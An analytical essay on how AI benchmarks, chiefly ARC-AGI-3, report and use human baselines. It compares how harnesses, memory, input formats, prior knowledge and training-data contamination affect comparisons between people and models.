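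Many benchmark papers don't make clear what kind of human score they report. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. No human baseline appeared in 52 of them, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only about a fifth gave both the score and the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit for the people taking the test.

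Details of this kind can change whether a model outperforms people. Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 of these questions under four viewing conditions. Average accuracy was 67% when participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark the gap between conditions was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who saw the picture briefly, but only six beat those who had unlimited time.

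Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous capabilities have worked out what a report should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge after consulting 23 experts. For a human baseline, it asks for:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the organizers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample
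- summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty, and a reason for choosing those statistics
- any differences between the test that people took and the one the AI system took
- the time allowed and the time people actually spent
- the resources people could use and how the organizers motivated them
- any sign of poor effort or failure to follow instructions.

In this field, low effort from participants lowers the human baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a benchmark of learning, a low baseline makes an AI system look like a better learner than it is.

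Leaving out the human score can mislead just as much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three frontier models. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and this comparison showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison was not exact.

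By the same standard, ARC Prize has documented its human study better than most benchmark designers, but with some gaps:

| Item | What ARC Prize has published on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 486 or 458 in total; exact numbers per game for the public games |
| Recruitment | Members of the public, with no account of how ARC Prize found them |
| Qualifications | None required; a summary of participants' backgrounds |
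| Incentives | $115–140 per session, plus $5 per finished game |
| Time | Limits of 20 and 30 minutes, and median times |
| Exclusions | A description of the low-effort sessions, but not their number |
| Spread | 342 full replays for the public games, none for the hidden ones |

ARC Prize could easily supply the missing number of exclusions. For the hidden games, it could publish the numbers of players and finishers and the range of action counts for each level without revealing anything about the rules. This would matter more than further detail on the public games, because the official scores depend on the hidden ones.

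### Average people, motivated novices and experts

Even a perfectly documented baseline can be used to answer only one question. ARC Prize defines AGI by what "a human" can learn, but humans vary so much that this definition doesn't settle which people to test.

A claim that AI has reached the level of ordinary people should rest on a comparison with the average score of everyone in a representative sample, including those who fail or lose interest. This is the most natural reading of "human-level" in a headline. It is also the easiest baseline to beat, and it partly measures patience. Someone who leaves a puzzle after four minutes may have been unable to solve it or may have preferred to do something else, and we can't tell which from a test score.

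A test of learning ability has more reason to use motivated novices, meaning people who have never seen the task but want to do well. An AI system doesn't get bored, so comparing it with bored people measures a difference in motivation rather than in learning ability. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to using such novices. It recruits people without special training, pays them to succeed and takes its baseline only from those who finished the level. That last restriction goes too far because it excludes people who tried hard and failed along with those who didn't try. It would be better to screen for effort before the scored games begin, as Liu and colleagues did with their practice level, and then count everyone who passed the screening.

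Experts are the right baseline for testing whether an AI system can do what currently takes years of training. McCaslin and colleagues recommend them for tests of biological and chemical knowledge, because an AI system that performs like an expert could help untrained people do what only experts could do before. They also insist that a report define the expertise, since a doctorate in one branch of biology may help little with a question about another.

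It is less obvious who the experts are in a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between people's performance and their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or self-reported aptitude for puzzles. Programmers or keen puzzle solvers might still do better at games, since self-reports are a crude measure and the study used static puzzles. But the result suggests that recruiting people by profession would be a poor way of finding the best learners.

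Testing would be a more reliable way to find exceptionally good human learners. ARC Prize could give a large group of people one set of games, select the most efficient tenth and then measure those people on a second set. The second set is necessary because some of the top tenth would have been lucky on the first. Their results on the second set would be a useful baseline now that the strongest systems use far fewer actions than the median finisher.

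## Giving people and machines the same conditions

A fair comparison requires giving people and the AI system the same test, as well as choosing the right people. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to use exactly the same procedure for both, so that neither gets extra information or advice. People and models play the same games and choose from the same inputs.

People and models still work under very different conditions. A person at the testing centre sees a coloured picture, points with a mouse and remembers what they were trying to do. A model in the Standard harness, ARC Prize's minimal setup, receives the screen as rows of numbers, must give coordinates to click and loses its private reasoning after every move. Such differences can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, has scored from 13% to 100% on the 25 public games, depending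 on the software around it.

Giving people and machines "the same conditions" could mean giving them the same information, or giving them information they can use equally easily. A model that receives the 64 by 64 grid of numbers has the same information as a person who sees the picture, because the grid encodes the whole picture. But few people would call the test fair if the person had to play from a printout of those 4,096 numbers.

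### Pictures and number grids

*VISTA* provides the best evidence on input format. It changed one part of Sol's setup at a time. In ARC Prize's minimal harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when given number grids and 47.3% when given pictures of the same screens.

Some of this gain may come from memory. A number grid takes about 4,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, while a picture of the same screen takes about 300. The minimal harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 grids, and a single move can produce several grids. Pictures may therefore have let Sol see much more of its game. Switching from pictures back to number grids hardly changed the score in the full harness, which gives the model other ways to look back.

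*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that perception is the main obstacle in these games. On the first level of ls20, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made 200 to 300 moves without finishing when it was given the number grid. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a picture, and in 6 with a picture and the ability to run code. The human baseline is about 10 moves. Each format got only one trial on one level, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction of the effect agrees with the VISTA result.

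ARC Prize came to the opposite conclusion at the launch. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format can't be what limits frontier models, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved a variant of one game through the same interface with a suitable harness. But that harness let the model run Python code on its observations, and a program can easily read a number grid. The result shows that a model can get around the format with the right tools, though the format may still be a serious handicap without them.

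Smaller formatting choices also matter, but less. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine ways of writing the older, static puzzles as text. Comma-separated values worked best, and a poor choice typically lowered performance by about 10%. Some very compact encodings did much worse. For images, the VISTA researchers found that 256 pixels per side worked about as well as 512, while 128 was too few. When they drew the same games in 3D without changing the rules, Sol's score fell from 99.0% to 84.1%.

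A harness can also give the model more information than a person would see. Banwait graded several ways of presenting a screen against a 28-point answer key. A plain cell-by-cell text description earned 3 points, while one that added spatial relations and guesses about what each object was for earned 25. On a harder level of ls20, the model used up all its moves when it had only screenshots, but finished in 6 moves when it also had an explanation of the objects and rules. Working out what the objects are for is part of the puzzle, so a model with such an explanation takes an easier test than the people in San Francisco did.

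People and models also enter their moves differently. A person clicks on an object, while a model has to give the column and row as whole numbers from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*. A model isn't penalized for a malformed reply, but a person who misclicks has probably used up an action. Number grids help models give coordinates because they show exact positions. In the VISTA tests, a tool for reading the exact colour of chosen pixels raised Sol's score from 94.1% to 99.0%.

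ARC Prize has a reason to use text, since its leaderboard is open to models that can't process images. For models that can process them, pictures would be closer than text to what people see.

### Memory between moves

The effect of memory became clear when OpenAI investigated its models' poor results. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The models sometimes noticed what an action did but never fitted it into a general rule, or finished one level without learning anything useful for the next. OpenAI then examined Sol's games, saw similar confusion and traced much of it to the harness.

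After each move, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. As a game went on, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

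OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Sol scored far below that with the original settings, but only ten points below it with its memory intact.

The VISTA researchers went further. Each row of this table adds something to the row above:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Minimal harness with number grids | 13.3% |
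| Pictures instead of number grids | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% |
| A store of every past screen, which the model can search and enlarge | 94.1% |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.0% |

The fourth row seems closest to the position of a person in the testing centre, who saw pictures and kept their train of thought but had no notepad and couldn't replay earlier screens. Most of the remaining 33 points come from aids the human participants didn't have. The store of past screens alone added 24. This store is a much better memory than any person has, since the model can retrieve an exact copy of a screen from hundreds of moves ago.

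Each aid seems to make up partly for the lack of the others, so the gain from any one aid depends on which others the model has. Memory added 25 points in OpenAI's test, which used number grids, but only 14 in the VISTA tests, which used pictures. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the finding that number grids do little harm once a model can look back at earlier screens.

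ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show the effect of memory on the hidden games. ARC Prize ran the model in the Standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves and uses compaction. It tried six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
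| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Presumably a model that has to reconstruct the game every turn needs to think hard each time, while one that remembers its conclusions can reuse them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

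Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries over to the next turn, while thinking done in private at the low setting might be lost. Each score comes from a single run, but a gap of 18 points over 55 games is probably not chance.

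The gap of about 30 points that Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra follows the same pattern.

### Tools, prompts and control

ARC Prize's human participants had no scratch pad and no way to run code. ARC Prize also turns tools off by default in its official tests of models, although a provider could be running its own tools where ARC Prize can't see them. Many of the highest scores on the public games, however, come from agents that write programs.

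The launch paper reports that ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the games, then tested these harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search and reorganize its record of past moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35.

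ARC Prize took the contrast as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example doesn't support this very well, because the harness helped enormously on TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on. BP35 may have been too hard for Opus 4.6, since most people didn't finish it either.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and a script to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't consider the conditions equivalent to those of its human study.

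The benefit of telling a model how to use its tools is less clear. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of an agent on the public games, all of which could run code. The first only had to describe the game's rules in words. The second also had to maintain a working program that simulated the game, the third had to keep simplifying that program, and the fourth had to check it against every recorded move.

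| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The fourth version always did best, but it beat the worst version by only 5 to 14 points. Changing the model or its reasoning effort often made a larger difference. Requiring a program without any checks lowered the score in three of the four cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, updated agents scored 96.0% using words and 98.8% using a checked program.

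Each of these numbers comes from one attempt per game, and a single attempt can go badly wrong. The fourth version scored 4.8% on the game r11l in its strongest setting, but between 48% and 100% in the weaker ones.

Prompts and control software matter even when they give the model no new facts. In a later study, Rodionov held the model, the tools and the information about the game constant. These are the average scores on the public games for the weakest and strongest of the four settings:

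| Version of the agent | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Told to continue until the task is done | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Told to stop and report when unsure | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts the level after a game over | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Instructions and control designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 97.9% |

The script only applied a rule the agent already knew, to restart after a game over, but it still added 11 points with GPT-5.5. When the agent stopped to report, it received no human help, only an automatic message to carry on. The versions that scored higher also used more computation, which may account for part of the gain. The difference between the simplest and the most specialized version fell from 26 points to 8 with the stronger model, so stronger models may be better at developing such habits on their own.

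ARC Prize has also changed its default prompt. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, linked to a new version that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. People remember without being invited to, so the change makes the test more similar for people and models. But it also means scores in the Standard harness from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

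Human studies also differ in the instructions they give participants. Liu and colleagues gave theirs a tutorial on the interface controls before the first game, while ARC Prize gave no task-specific instructions.

### Mismatched comparisons

The effect of a harness is easy to overstate because developers can test on the public games, while official scores come from the semi-private ones. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. AVO, originally built to optimize software for graphics chips, can run code, keeps a lasting memory, and has a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls.

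The 100% is for the public games, but the baseline matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for the semi-private games. The VISTA researchers calculated from the official results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness, so the gain on the same games was about 59 points rather than 70. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because it had little time, so part of the remaining gain could come from a different effort setting. VISTA also reached 100% with Opus 5, at extra-high effort.

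The same mistake can reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3%, obtained with OpenAI's settings, with Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7%, higher than Sol.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether the public or semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize calls them harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Results from ARC Prize's own harness support the paper, since both of these models did better on the public games (13.3% against 7.8% for Sol, and 40.7% against 30.2% for Opus 5).

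Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead just as much. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the Provider Adapter and Sol the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain that is still very large, but 55 points instead of 92.

### The dispute over harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize refused to use specialized harnesses for its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, and it thought a harness made for the benchmark would add the intelligence of the harness's designers. It also thought future AGI systems wouldn't need outside help tailored to each new task. To show how far such help could go, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It listed results from other harnesses on a separate community leaderboard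 and did not normally verify them.

OpenAI objected that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone always has to choose how the model gets its information and what it keeps. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and Codex. In its view, a harness that deletes this reasoning tests a system that OpenAI's customers don't use.

These two arguments are partly about different things. Replaying human moves or telling a model what to look for in these games clearly adds knowledge about the test, but letting the model remember its own thoughts does not. Deleting the reasoning, as the Standard harness does, is also a design choice, and it hurts some models more than others.

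Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this in his response to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

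This distinction is sensible but isn't always easy to apply. Rodionov ran the simplest version of his agent unchanged on ARC-AGI-3, on labyrinths and on practical computer tasks, so it isn't specific to any of them. The second version adds an instruction to stop and report, which he developed through experiments on ARC-AGI-3. That version therefore benefited from work on the benchmark, even though the instruction never mentions the games. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to be built into commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, so what counts as outside help may change from year to year.

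Since September 2026, ARC Prize's policy has been to report the two conditions separately. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory its provider designed for it.

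Both questions are useful, but the first isn't entirely neutral, because an identical interface can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the two companies' models were tested under the same rules but with different amounts of memory.

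ARC Prize's labelling is also incomplete, because its *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Anyone reading down the column will make the comparison that TNW had to correct. A second column would prevent this.

### What people would need for a matching test

Each setup for an AI system corresponds to a different test of people, and only one of these tests has taken place:

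| AI setup | What the model has | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Its own notes, while its private reasoning disappears after each move | Someone who can take notes but keeps losing their train of thought |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with summaries of older parts | Someone without a notepad, as in San Francisco |
| VISTA | Reasoning, notes and every past screen | Someone with a notepad and a recording they can rewind |
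| AVO, PRO-LONG and Rodionov's agents | Files, and the ability to write and run code | A programmer with a computer |

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of ARC Prize's two conditions for comparing AI with the existing human baseline, because people normally remember why they made their last move, and a test of human learning wouldn't make them forget it. However, a model can recall its recent reasoning word for word, which people can't, and it probably still has to read the screen as numbers. A closer match would give the model pictures and continuous memory, but no notes, stored screens or code. The fourth row of the VISTA table comes close to this, but it covers only one model on the public games.

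The systems with notes and code need a different human baseline. ARC Prize could randomly assign new participants to play without aids, with a notepad, or with a notepad and a recording of their game, and calculate a separate baseline for each group. Suppose the notepad and recording let the median finisher use 20% fewer actions. Because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, a system below the cap on every level would keep 64% of its score, so 60% would become 38%. The best systems would lose little. VISTA with Opus 5 used 57% fewer actions in total than the human baseline, so the aids would have to cut people's actions by more than half to close that gap.

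A baseline for people with code would be harder to obtain. Most members of the public can't program, so giving them Python wouldn't help them, and testing only programmers would change the group as well as the conditions. The fairest design would test the same programmers with and without Python, using different games each time. They would also need more than the 30 minutes ARC Prize allowed per game, since writing a simulator takes people far longer than models.

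## Prior knowledge and the novelty of tasks

Two players can have the same screen, controls and memory aids and still face different tasks, because one may already know how the game works. People come to ARC-AGI-3 with years of experience with objects and usually with video games, while language models have trained on text about many games and possibly on puzzles that imitate ARC Prize's.

ARC Prize doesn't measure this knowledge, and instead tries to build games in which it gives neither people nor models much of an advantage.

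### How much people rely on familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a small platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They redrew it several times, hiding different cues but keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 new players, recruited online, who knew the controls but not the goal.

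| What the players saw | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
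| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All information about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

The 20 minutes in the last row is probably an underestimate. Many people quit that version, even after the researchers raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25, and nobody was allowed to play for more than 30 minutes. Many participants said they could solve it only by memorizing it.

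To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a simpler game and used it to train a program that learns by trial and error. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patches of an image in the same way, a useful assumption that was built in before the program had seen any game.

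People who played this simpler game needed about 3,000 key inputs in the original version and 6,500 in a repainted one, while the program needed about four million in each. If these human averages were the baselines in ARC Prize's formula, a system that took 6,500 actions on both versions would score 21% on the original and 100% on the repainted one. A human baseline therefore partly reflects how well a game fits what people expect.

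The two most damaging single changes were hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different. ARC Prize's games have no ladders or spikes, but they have distinct objects, and things that look alike generally behave alike. Players therefore still have the two kinds of cue that helped most in this experiment.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a game with a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. The players assumed that the princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game without looking around. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

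### Analogies to other games

Liu and colleagues looked for prior knowledge in what people said while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In 37 of 144 successful human runs (25.7%), the player drew an analogy to something outside the game. One participant thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. AI agents drew outside analogies in 26 of 119 successful runs (21.8%). One agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

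The difference between 25.7% and 21.8% could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Both figures measure how often players mentioned outside knowledge, not how often they used it. A player who sees a wall and expects it to block the way is unlikely to say so.

Liu and colleagues also compared when a player first recognized a rule with when the rule first took effect. People recognized 4.0% of rules before seeing them in action, while the AI systems recognized between 5.6% and 13.2%. The difference could mean that models have more prior knowledge of such games, but models also write down more of their guesses than people say aloud. Liu and colleagues warn that early recognition doesn't show that a model was trained on the game, because a player can sometimes work out a rule from the opening screen or an earlier level.

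The human runs and the 119 agent runs were all successful, so neither percentage includes analogies that caused a run to fail. ARC Prize found many such analogies when it reviewed weaker models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 mistook the new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others, then wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, and scored zero. A model that has read about thousands of games can draw on more useful comparisons than most people can, but also on more wrong ones.

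### How the designers try to keep the games new

ARC Prize's main safeguard is to restrict the games to core knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds:

- objects, which persist and can move, collide or hide one another
- basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside
- basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing
- agents, meaning that some things in the game act on purpose and pursue goals.

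The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures of things such as flowers and keys, and don't rely on conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore can't win through vocabulary or general knowledge, and the human baseline depends less on language and schooling. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) call the design "culture-fair" and conclude that it puts people and machines on an equal footing.

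That conclusion goes too far, because people and machines can differ greatly in how well they use core knowledge. A person sees an object at a glance, while a model that receives rows of numbers has to work out which cells belong together. The restriction also can't remove what people know about games in general. Dubey and colleagues mention the assumptions that a game has a goal and that moving up or to the right usually means progress, and neither depends on on-screen text.

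The designers also require every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. To test whether two of their games were distinct, they checked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

This is a very lenient test. Suppose each game takes a 100-line program and the two programs have 80 lines in common. A combined program needs 120 lines, which is 40% less than 200. That is below the 50% threshold, so the games count as distinct. If all the programs were as short as possible, almost no pair could fail. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either game, so it can save 50% only if the two shortest programs are equally long and a single program of that length solves both games. Real programs are longer than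 necessary, so the test might still catch near-duplicates when someone finds a short general solution. A threshold of 25% would be more useful, since it would reject two games whose solutions are equally long and have half their lines in common.

The test also seems to compare ARC Prize's games only with one another, so the designers would have had to judge for themselves how closely the games resemble commercial ones. The comparisons with peg solitaire and Lights Out suggest that some resemblance remains.

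Another set of checks uses software that plays each game at random, first for up to 50,000 moves and then for a million, to confirm that random play doesn't beat any level after the first. The software also maps the situations a player can reach and the actions that link them, then uses the map to estimate how often random play would win. These checks are good evidence that players won't win by luck, but not that the game is new to them. An ordinary large maze with a distant exit would pass because random play would rarely solve it, even though nearly everyone already knows what to do in a maze.

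Finally, ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones. It deliberately left many of the hidden games' rules out of the public set. The public set is also much smaller than the hidden one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. A developer who studies all 25 public games therefore learns the format and some of the rules, but can't learn the solutions to the hidden games. One entrant in the 2026 competition found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*.

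This is the strongest of the safeguards. But the hidden games are also harder than the public ones, so a system's lower score on them may be only partly due to its familiarity with the public games.

### Two kinds of overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't help with new cases. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the word more broadly, for any preparation that raises the score without making the system better at unfamiliar problems in general.

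Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. For example, someone who has played ls20 could use the prompt to tell the model to transform the symbol and bring it to the matching object. The model would need far fewer actions, but only because a person had done the learning.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this kind of game in general. A developer could train a model on a hundred thousand generated games with coloured grids and the same seven inputs. Even if none of the benchmark's games were among them, the model would start the benchmark knowing how such games tend to work. It would be like the veteran in the earlier example, who took as many actions as the newcomer but already knew most of the solution.

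Hidden games protect well against task-specific overfitting but much less well against domain-specific overfitting. ARC Prize describes how a developer could overfit a model to the domain of its older puzzles. The model writes new puzzles, attempts them and checks its answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, little in the test is likely to be unfamiliar to the model. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 competition winners used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The competition allowed this, but the human testers prepared very differently.

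*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) helps to separate memory for particular tasks from broader improvement. Each system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. The rules recur with new grids, so remembering a rule helps but remembering an answer does not. Each demonstration and each wrong answer adds to the system's penalty. The researchers then freeze the system and test it on new puzzles, first with the old rules and then with rules it has not seen. They compare its penalties with those of an identical system that forgets everything between puzzles.

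| Method | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, storing a program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, storing a program for each rule | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

The 3% and 5% are indistinguishable from zero, so the stored programs helped only with rules the system had already seen. Training the model itself also helped with new rules, but these still came as coloured-grid puzzles in the same format, so ARC Prize would presumably count much of the improvement as preparation for the domain. Testing whether the model had become a better learner would require a quite different kind of task.

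ARC Prize says its official leaderboard will discount gains from targeting the benchmark "to the extent possible". It can read a harness and refuse one that contains game-specific advice, but it can't inspect a model's training data, so it depends largely on the company's word about domain-specific training. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the hidden games is therefore strong evidence that it hadn't simply memorized solutions, but much weaker evidence that the format was new to it.

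### The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning

The older benchmarks provide the clearest sign that such training data can affect a test. Models receive their puzzles as grids of numbers, while people see them in a viewer that assigns a colour to each number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which both match the official colour code.

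This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even a model that knew which ten colours the puzzles use would match both numbers by luck only once in 90 tries. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, enough for the model to recognize a puzzle from its format alone. They couldn't tell whether Google had included the material on purpose.

Gemini 3 could have learned the colour code without seeing the answers, from papers and computer code about the original puzzles, which have been public since 2019. Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity helps models but can't say by how much. Vahdati and colleagues have the same difficulty with the whole series. Larger models do better on each version, but nobody can separate better reasoning from contamination, meaning test material that has got into the training data.

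In 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on the public ones. This was legitimate, because ARC Prize had published those puzzles for training. But ARC Prize couldn't tell how much of the score was due to that training, because it had no result for the same model without it. Only OpenAI could have supplied that version for comparison.

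### Whether to equalize, measure or accept prior knowledge

If priors were equalized so that neither side knew anything useful about the games, a difference in action counts would have to come from how they explored, learned and planned. But when Dubey and colleagues kept players from using their knowledge of objects, the players wandered almost at random. A baseline from such a game would be a poor measure of how people normally learn. The game wouldn't necessarily be fair to the machine either, since a model may have useful assumptions that the designers don't know about.

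A more promising approach is to use rules that contradict what both people and models expect. Liu and colleagues recommend this for future benchmarks, along with games in which simple parts produce complicated effects that nobody can guess from the opening screen. Experience with ordinary physics would help little in a game where heavy objects rise and walls attract the player. Such rules might still hurt people more than models, or the reverse, so researchers would have to test both.

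Designers could keep more natural games if they measured players' priors. The simplest method is to show players the opening screen and ask them to predict the rules and the goal before they move. Designers could also ask people how often they play video games and publish separate baselines for frequent players and everyone else. For models, developers could search the training data for the games and others closely resembling them, which outsiders can't do.

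Lenton and colleagues' comparison with a forgetful copy could also be adapted to ARC-AGI-3. Suppose people who have played levels 1 to 3 of a game finish level 4 in 30 actions, while a separate group who start at level 4 need 60, so playing the earlier levels halves the number of actions. If a model needs 20 actions with the earlier levels and 21 without them, it saves only 5%. It needs fewer actions than either group of people, but it learned almost nothing from the earlier levels that it needed on level 4. Either it already knew the rules or it worked them out very quickly on level 4, and its first few moves might show which. The method requires two groups of people because people can't forget the earlier levels once they have played them.

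The case for accepting priors is that applying old knowledge to new situations is a large part of intelligence. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025, with Chollet as a co-author) argues that test games should be intuitive for ordinary people, because the aim is to find out whether AI can adapt to the kinds of worlds people live in, and human expectations are suited to those worlds. An employer who uses an AI agent on unfamiliar software also cares little whether it succeeds by learning quickly or by drawing on broad knowledge from its training.

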